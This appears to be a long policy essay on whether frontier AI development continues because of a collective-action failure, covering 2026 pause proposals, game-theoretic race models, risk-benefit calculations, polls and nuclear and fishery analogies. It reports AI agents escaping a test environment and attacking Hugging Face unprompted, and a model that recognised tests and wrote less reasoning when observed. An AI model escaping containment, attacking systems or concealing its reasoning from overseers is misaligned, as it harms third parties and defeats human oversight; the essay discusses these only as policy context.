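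There is still a reasonable case for the clause. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help protects fewer people. This argument is strongest for misuse and much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrollable system could do damage of its own.

### What the employees asked for

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. "I think so," he said, adding that coordination "is hard", according to a transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*. By June, headlines reported that Anthropic had called for a pause. In *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. He thought the company was using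 the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead, and noted that the talk of a pause was well timed for its upcoming share sale. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, said that a slowdown that depended on every rival joining was "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Such offers are weak evidence, since they cost nothing if at least one rival is sure to refuse.

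*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that AI company employees signed in July, lists 1,171 signatories. It warns that companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The petition avoids the question of whether to stop, but it asks the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development at the frontier.

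The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use it yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the statement, thought this distinction allowed so many people to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Their employees therefore risked little by signing, and their signatures are weak evidence that they would give anything up.

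The signatures may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, each hunter needs to know that the others are willing to stay, and that they know he is too. A public list of names helps provide that knowledge, particularly when it includes Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing a mechanism themselves before the government got involved, and signatories this senior could have begun that work.

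### The September call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He said two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over enough computers to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

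He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
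3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it made no such commitment to a slower pace. Amodei said that a coordinated plan would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead, so he was asking for restraint that would leave everyone's competitive position unchanged. The collective-action explanation predicts this request, but a market leader would also ask for the same thing.

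Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no promise. Anthropic had taken a step and invited its rivals to match it, and within a day OpenAI said it would. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying development, but OpenAI's response makes a stag hunt look possible.

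Competition for staff may have mattered as well as competition between products. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned earlier that week, saying companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had left two weeks before the essay appeared.

### Washington and Beijing reply

President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly on the most advanced AI.

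Trump's remark fits two games. He may have preferred a race to a mutual slowdown because he expected to win it, which would be a deadlock if China also preferred a race. Or he may have assumed that China would never slow down. Neither government had tested this by offering to slow down together.

Whatever its intentions, China had reason to be suspicious of Amodei's plan, which combined safety talks with continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. China would have had to accept a slower race while the United States kept its lead and its better equipment. The Soviet Union faced a similar offer in the Baruch Plan, which would have stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs.

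On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not slow development, but it suggests that both governments saw some shared danger even while they rejected a slower pace.

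The American government could hardly claim that it was unable to control AI companies. That summer Trump had moved from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of some models because of the risk to computer security, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The companies also have reason to want the government's help, since competition law may forbid market leaders to agree on how fast to improve their products, as The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* points out. If the government enforces that law and declines to set a common pace itself, the companies have no way to bind one another, which is the third test for a collective-action failure.

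Some members of Congress were ready to stop all the American companies at once. In August Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development, and threatened to act in the Senate if they did not. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law.

Amodei's objections to an outright ban went beyond the fear that other countries would carry on. A company leader who would stop if rivals did might have welcomed the bill, at least as a start.

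### What had happened by December

In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that the company was making safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards.

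Rodriguez says the pause lasted a few weeks and came after a new model, Astra, was found to be extremely good at hacking. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. Competition is probably part of the explanation, but a company that trusted its own safeguards might have released the model even without rivals.

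Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and held back the general release of some new models. Amodei (2026) described these voluntary steps in a second essay, also on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a federal law. Staff used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

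Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait probably has a small effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by about a day and a half, and a 90-day wait delays it by nine days.

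| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has made the same commitment |
| Delays in training | A few weeks at OpenAI; at least six weeks at Anthropic |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days at Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Common limits for American companies | Under discussion |
| Federal law to slow development | Proposed |
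| International agreement | First steps towards a US-China incident hotline |

The blog Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's six-week delay meant much. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. On 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the papers for its stock-market listing. The blog accepts that there was a real delay, since a false statement in those papers would carry legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic released new Claude models to customers on 22 September and 9 November.

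By its own account, Anthropic has made larger sacrifices. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead. If so, competition did not stop Anthropic from waiting four months when it thought the danger was high enough, though it may have felt able to wait because it was ahead.

### Rivals inside the building

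The one step that two competitors had promised to take was to use outside evaluators, and competition soon limited what those evaluators could tell the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

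Competition is a believable reason for withholding the details here, since a full account of how a company doubled its speed would help anyone trying to do the same. The inspectors who counted Russian and American warheads solved a similar problem with covers that hid the design but left the number visible. AI developers need an equivalent measure that shows their pace without revealing their methods. Until they have one, companies will keep withholding information from evaluators as trade secrets. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies have already fallen short of the full employee-like access they promised, mainly for this reason.

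Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures in September: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. In November Pachocki suggested another, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model's prediction of the next word is about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower number means a better model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures over several years and proposed that each company promise not to go below a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

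Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay at the agreed loss and still make its models far more capable. Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and Kaplan says outsiders' estimates have usually been too high.

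Two rival companies had now shown each other figures they would normally keep secret. This resembles the way Russia and the United States used to exchange lists of weapons under New START, except that each company measured itself and no inspector checked the results. The companies' exchange does not yet restrain anyone, and a limit would need a way to verify the figures.

### Should one company stop alone?

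Arguments about pausing AI often go wrong because one side means a mutual pause and the other hears a unilateral one. Scott Alexander satirized this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a March 2026 dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter keeps explaining that America and China would both stop, and an opponent keeps asking what happens when China races ahead.

Later in the year Alexander wrote about people who do want a unilateral pause. He called their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects others to continue, that its worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever its rivals do.

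In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz says Alexander supports a global AI pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without a pause, much of humanity's chance of survival depends on how carefully companies build AI. If the most careful people stop building it, they leave the work to others and lose their influence over it.

Suppose three companies have an equal chance of being first. If the most careful one won, the risk of disaster would be 10%; if either of the others won, it would be 20%. The overall risk is about 16.7%. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 20%, so leaving makes the world safer only if there is more than a one-in-six chance that it persuades the others to stop. But if the two remaining companies felt less hurried and slowed down enough to reduce their risk from 20% to 16%, its leaving would make the world safer even if neither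 stopped.

The calculation also depends on the company being safer than its rivals, and every developer has a reason to believe that about itself.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander. He argues first that it is unethical to help build something that might kill everyone without a very good reason, and that people doing so should stop and tell others to stop too. He also thinks resignations with public warnings clearly work. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came in the same week, which fits this view, although Amodei says he had been changing his mind for months.

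Geoffrey Irving thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own, which also counts against Alexander. If he is right, "we can't stop unless they do" is partly an excuse. A company could test this by publicly stopping for a few months, inviting its rivals to do the same, and starting again if they refused.

In the model from the LessWrong post, with a 20% risk of losing control, a mutual race is worth −18 to each side and a mutual pause is worth 0. A company that stops for good while its rival carries on gets −26, so stopping makes sense only if it thinks the rival is at least 31% likely to follow. A temporary pause risks much less. If a failed attempt reduced the company's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, the company would get −18.8 instead of −18. Pausing would then be worthwhile if the rival had more than about a 4% chance of following.

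At a 5% risk, the same model is a prisoner's dilemma. The rival would gain by continuing to race, so the company would lose a little by pausing, and the pause would probably show only that an agreement needs penalties.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused to finish their own safety work, and neither made restarting depend on what its rivals did. Their delays therefore did not test whether rivals would slow down too. A pause could test that only if rivals could see it and it lasted long enough for them to decide whether to join.

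Even a good experiment with pausing might not change anyone's behaviour. If rivals carried on, they might be unwilling ever to stop, they might doubt the pause was real, or they might be behind and see a chance to catch up. Whatever the reason, a company that wanted to continue could take their decision as proof that it had no choice. If rivals did stop, the company might find other reasons to start again.

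In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined, and suspects he would say no.

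Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not make this promise depend on what competitors do, so he evidently thinks Anthropic could stop alone if the danger were great enough. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

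## What besides competition keeps developers going?

Two of Amodei's reasons for continuing, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply if Anthropic had no rivals. Money and ambition might too. If a single company owned all AI development, like the sole owner of a fishery, and would still keep building, then competition would not fully explain why developers keep going.

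### One optimist is enough

People disagree about whether superintelligence would do more good than harm, and a single willing developer may be enough to bring it about. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and call it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each carry out a project that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if they estimate that the project's value is above zero. Their estimates are right on average, but the person with the highest estimate in effect decides for all.

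Suppose the project's true value is −1, and each actor's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead if the error is above +1, and the probability *p* of this is about 16%. The chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Who decides | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One actor | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% |
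| Any one of ten | 82% |
| A majority of five | 3% |
| Five who act on their average estimate | 1% |

Nobody in this example is selfish or afraid of a rival. The curse is weaker when a project is clearly bad. If the true value is −2, at least one of the five goes ahead only 11% of the time.

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin was not trying to get ahead of them.

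People who know about the curse can partly correct for it by acting only when their estimate of the action's value is high. They can also decide as a group. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

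But group decisions can fail for the same reason. If a pause in AI development would be worth +1 and needed the consent of five governments, there would be a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refused.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour deferring to the group, since much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. A critical post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. But mavericks’ successes may be easier to remember than their failures, and a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to undo.

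The percentages in the table probably don't apply to AI, because they assume independent errors. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, and if all five made the same error, the chance would fall back to 16%. On the other hand, people who think superintelligence is a bad idea rarely start companies to build it, so the developers are probably more optimistic than a random group of experts.

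Disagreement about the danger explains why someone who thinks it is small would continue, but not why someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% would, unless that person also expects enormous benefits. If one company controlled all AI development, the outcome would depend on whether a pessimist or an optimist ran it.

### How much risk are the benefits worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI could raise consumption by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. He stresses that he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

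Americans' choices about risk suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That loss is smaller than the 10% gain, so it is worth using the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12%, and the best choice is to stop at once.

At a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should stop using the AI once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call a risk aversion of 1, they should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit,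 and they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

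For most people, longer lives would justify much more risk than greater wealth. Additional wealth adds less and less to wellbeing, while medical advances and disasters both change a person's chance of dying.

Jones includes future generations, which critics often say this kind of reasoning ignores. Their effect on the acceptable risk depends on what AI can do. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

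That last figure depends on assuming that death rates would never improve without AI. If people could reach the same cures later by a safer route, going ahead now would gain only the years in between. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added this option to the model, and his corrected calculations show that a pause is sometimes best.

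Even if the benefits justify building AI, they don't justify building it carelessly. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considered, even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight.

### How long is it worth waiting?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. It considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

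That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model includes delay, during which safety work lowers the risk but people keep dying of other causes. Let *p* be the current risk of disaster, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Waiting a little longer adds to life expectancy if

*pr* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

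Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is 5%, launching at once is best. The best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%.

These results rely on a death rate that is too high for short delays. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the best delay in the 20% case is about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since today's population would age in the meantime. Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5%, so their launch dates are probably too early as well.

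Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, because researchers learn most from testing the real system. A company with no rivals could pause at any time. Bostrom notes that any lead in the industry is only a few months, so developers who accept his argument may still need an agreement when the time comes to pause.

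Barnett (2026) wants AI development to go faster, as he explains in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He says nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years. At current death rates the figure is closer to 620 million, but that is still far more than the roughly 80 million expected deaths from a one-percentage-point risk of extinction.

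Barnett also doubts that waiting would make AI much safer. He argues that cars, planes and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that appeared. This is a good argument for technologies whose early failures most people survive and can learn from, but most people might not survive losing control of a superintelligence.

Barnett responds to the objection about future generations by arguing that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, so the disaster would fall mainly on the eight billion people alive today. He adds that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Others want humanity itself to continue. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, critics objected that people care about what happens to their children and the world after they die. Bostrom replied that he was examining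 one part of a fuller moral view and would not defend that part as the whole. Haggstrom called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient decides for himself while an AI company would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

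### Would the builders' own deaths keep them careful?

Some people who favour rapid development think developers' interests conflict little with everyone else's. They argue that developers would die in a catastrophe too, and that developers and their families would benefit from any cures the technology produced. On this view, the pace that suits developers should be close to the pace that suits society, even when several companies compete.

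Defenders of this view argued that companies that truly wanted everyone to slow down would lobby for rules that bound them all, and said that no such lobbying was happening. Their argument looks weaker by that test since Amodei's September call for a slower pace, which Altman and Musk endorsed, although none of the three was asking for a permanent halt.

People who share a danger can also have different interests if some of them gain more. Suppose everyone values the rest of their life at 100. An ordinary person for whom safe AI would add 5 to that should accept a risk of death of up to 5/105, or just under 5%. A founder who would gain 25 should accept up to 25/125, or 20%. At a risk of 10%, the founder would want to go ahead and everyone else would want to stop.

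Developers could gain a great deal by continuing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes the industry as a "gold rush" in which Anthropic and OpenAI are each seeking to dominate the market before share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that has signed long contracts for chips and electricity also needs growing sales to pay for them. Staff who own shares would lose money if the company stopped, and researchers might lose their chance at a famous discovery. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed at Los Alamos for similar reasons.

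In Jones's model, the rich should be more cautious than the poor because extra consumption benefits them less. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. Entrepreneurs may also care more about fame or influence than about what they can buy.

Even developers without unusual ambition may be willing to take more risk than is rational for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks.

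A company with no rivals would still have most of these reasons to build AI, but it would have less reason to hurry because its customers could not go elsewhere while it ran more tests.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a May 2025 survey, only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly even if that meant making mistakes (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025). A year later, 71% said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

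Many people also expect little good from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. Only 17% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, while 42% expected a negative effect. 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Support for stopping AI development depends on the alternatives. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked about 1,000 likely voters to choose between paired policies for the most advanced systems. It found that 63% preferred an outright ban to no regulation, but 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. Both groups campaign on AI risk, so their choice of questions may have favoured caution. But the forced choices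 suggest that many people who would accept a ban would rather have safe AI.

Fear of extinction is probably not the main reason people want a slower pace. In a mid-2026 YouGov (2026) poll, only 22% agreed that everyone would die if anybody built superintelligence. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that about four in ten Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% considered it not too or not at all important. Someone who wants both a slower pace and an American lead would presumably prefer a slowdown that included China.

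If most voters want AI to slow down, Olson's argument about large groups may help explain why they have not made it happen. Most people leave the campaigning to others, while a handful of companies with billions of dollars at stake can organize much more easily. This is also a collective-action failure, but among the public rather than the developers.

### Talking a race into being

People may also race because they keep hearing that they are in a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated talk of a race as a danger separate from the race itself. The possible results they listed included cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

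The LessWrong model from earlier shows how this could happen. At a 20% risk of losing control, each side should pause if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. Suppose two governments are each 50% sure, so both are ready to pause. If speeches calling the race unavoidable reduce their confidence to 40%, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the speeches were right. At a 5% risk, the speeches would make no difference, because each side would race anyway.

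Believing that AI is inevitable can have a similar effect. Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* describes the usual reasoning inside AI companies, which is that if we don't build it, someone else will, and less responsibly. People who accept this can feel that their own work adds nothing to the danger. Altman used the argument in his 2015 email to Musk, which led to the creation of another competitor, OpenAI.

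*What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post from May 2025, argues that assuming cooperation is impossible helps make it impossible, and that arms control has at least partly succeeded. In the comments, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US said that an American pause would slow other countries too, because they would have less American research to copy. Another commenter replied that a pause would also let them catch up, leaving the United States less time for safety work later. Both could be right, since AI could advance more slowly overall while the gap between the leading countries narrowed.

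It is hard to tell how much of the AI race comes from people talking about it as a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh note that the talk also reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead in AI. But a race can continue without a real rival. The United States kept racing Germany to the atomic bomb after the Germans had given up, because the Americans did not know they had. An AI company might likewise keep racing if all its competitors quietly stopped, until it had good evidence that they had.

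Describing AI development as a race can also help people who want to continue for other reasons. As Grace wrote in Time, it strengthens the idea that researchers and investors need to pursue their own interests. A company can cite the race to argue against regulation, and a founder can cite it to reassure worried staff.

### Which explanations need a rival?

The expected benefits are the most direct alternative to the collective-action explanation. If developers would rather everyone continued than everyone stopped, whether to cure diseases or to get rich, they fail the first of the three tests. These motives explain why a company would refuse to stop for good much better than why it would refuse to slow down. A year of extra testing would only delay the cures and profits, so a company without rivals could often accept it.

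Disagreement about the danger can keep developers going on its own, or it can cause a collective-action failure. A developer who goes ahead because he thinks AI is safe is acting on his own judgment, not responding to what others do. But if four other developers would stop only if everyone did, they will keep going because he does, even though all four would rather everyone stopped.

Race talk mostly makes the problem worse, by making each side less confident that the other will hold back. Money can also make it worse. In the LessWrong model, with a disaster worth −90, doubling the prize for winning from 10 to 20 raises the risk of disaster at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt from 10% to 18%. At a risk of 15%, two companies that could have trusted each other to pause would then each be tempted to cheat.

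Developers' responses to an enforceable slowdown that bound all of them would help to distinguish these motives. A company that keeps building only because it fears its rivals should accept the slowdown. One that mainly wants the technology's benefits might accept a short delay but not a permanent ban, and one that mainly wants profits would probably try to shape the rules to keep its lead.

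## How far do the nuclear and fishing comparisons carry over to AI?

Whether governments could enforce a slowdown depends partly on the technology. AI is like a fishery in some ways and a nuclear arsenal in others, but it differs from both in a few important ways.

| Property | Ocean fishing | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Often hundreds or thousands of boats | Nine states | A few leading companies, with many followers |
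| Cost of entry | The price of a boat | Very high | High at the frontier, falling behind it |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly fishers and fishing towns | Both sides in a war, and many bystanders | Possibly everyone |
| How damage arrives | Gradually, though it is hard to measure | Suddenly | In small incidents so far, possibly in one disaster later |
| Can people undo it? | Often, over decades | They can dismantle weapons but not undo a war | Small incidents yes, loss of control perhaps not |
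| Everyday benefits | Food and income | None from a warhead | Many, at every stage |
| Can rivals see cheating? | Partly | Tests and missiles yes, secret plants less so | Large data centres probably, the work inside them not yet |
| Can an owner hold it without using it? | Yes, a boat can stay in port | Yes | Only if nobody runs it |

The fishing comparison explains well the ordinary commercial incentives behind AI. Nobody sets out to do harm, each company earns money by continuing, and its success attracts others. Most people want some AI, just as they want some fish, so an agreement would have to settle how much to build and how fast.

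But the fishing comparison is a poor guide to whether putting one owner in charge would be a good remedy for AI. A fishery's sole owner would leave more fish in the sea, and the worst the owner could do with that power is overcharge for fish. Dasdan warns that a single global AI project could end the race but give one organization permanent control over everyone else.

The nuclear comparison is better at explaining fear of a rival and why inspection matters so much. It is misleading about who is in charge, because governments ordered and paid for every warhead, while private companies build most AI and sell it to the public. Arms treaties also limited objects that changed slowly, such as missile silos. The same number of AI chips can produce a more capable model each year as methods improve, so a fixed limit on chips would gradually become less effective.

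### Building a weapon and using it

A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, and deterrence depends on each side keeping enough of them to answer an attack. Hunter Ash, the supporter of racing quoted earlier, argued in 2026 that AI allows no such standoff. If people who fear superintelligence are right about its power, he wrote, making it and firing it are the same action. If a country kept its promise not to build a superintelligence and a rival secretly built one that obeyed it, the first country would have nothing to retaliate with and the rival would win.

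Ash is partly right that building a model and using it are hard to separate. A model stored on a disk does nothing, and companies have held finished models back for months. But developers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and running it may be enough to cause harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were among about 1,200 that had escaped from a closed test environment. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95% of the 1,200 were running an internal research model. A test explosion shows whether a bomb works without starting a war, but there may be no equally safe way to test a superintelligence.

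Ash's argument is weaker on the temptation to build in secret, because if a superintelligence escapes control, its builder suffers too. In the race model used earlier, a secret builder with a 20% risk of losing control has an expected payoff of −10, so it would do better to hold back even if it were certain not to be caught. A 20% chance of nuclear retaliation that did the same damage would deter it equally.

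The two deterrents differ in who controls them. A rival can make nuclear retaliation more certain, whereas an AI builder can make its own loss of control less likely, or convince itself that it has. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems. If a builder reduced its risk to 5%, it could expect to gain 5 by building in secret, and the risk would no longer deter it. Better safety research would therefore make a race less dangerous but could also make a ban harder to keep.

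The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) adds that the risk of destroying oneself is a weaker deterrent than the threat of retaliation, because that risk is uncertain and disputed. Clear evidence that those racing to build AGI were likely to lose control of it would make the risk a stronger deterrent.

Ash also assumes that the loser could not hit back. The political scientist James Fearon argues instead, in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that even AGI would leave nuclear powers vulnerable to one another. An article in Lawfare treats whether they would remain vulnerable as the most important strategic question about AGI, since a country that could disable its rival's arsenal could threaten a nuclear strike without fearing one in return. If Fearon is right, a country that came second would keep its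 missiles and much of its bargaining power. Losing would then be less disastrous than Ash supposes, and a country would need less trust in its rival before agreeing to pause.

### Would there be a second try?

According to *Why AGI is not like climate change*, overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma but can turn into a stag hunt. Fishers gain less from cheating as the fish run out, they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats, and everyone can see the damage. The post argues that AI lacks all three features because it does not run out with use, the first superintelligence might settle the contest in a single round, and outsiders can't easily see a rival's progress or its safety failures.

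This account of fishing is too hopeful. Declining fish stocks discourage new boats, but fishers still don't benefit from restraint unless they can also punish cheats. The damage may also be hard to see, as it was with northern cod. Gradual damage gives people time to learn, but they may not use it.

The account of AI leaves out the possibility that smaller accidents will come first. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and Amodei called for a slower pace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to relatively quick cooperation between rivals, and suggests that an AI disaster or near miss could do the same.

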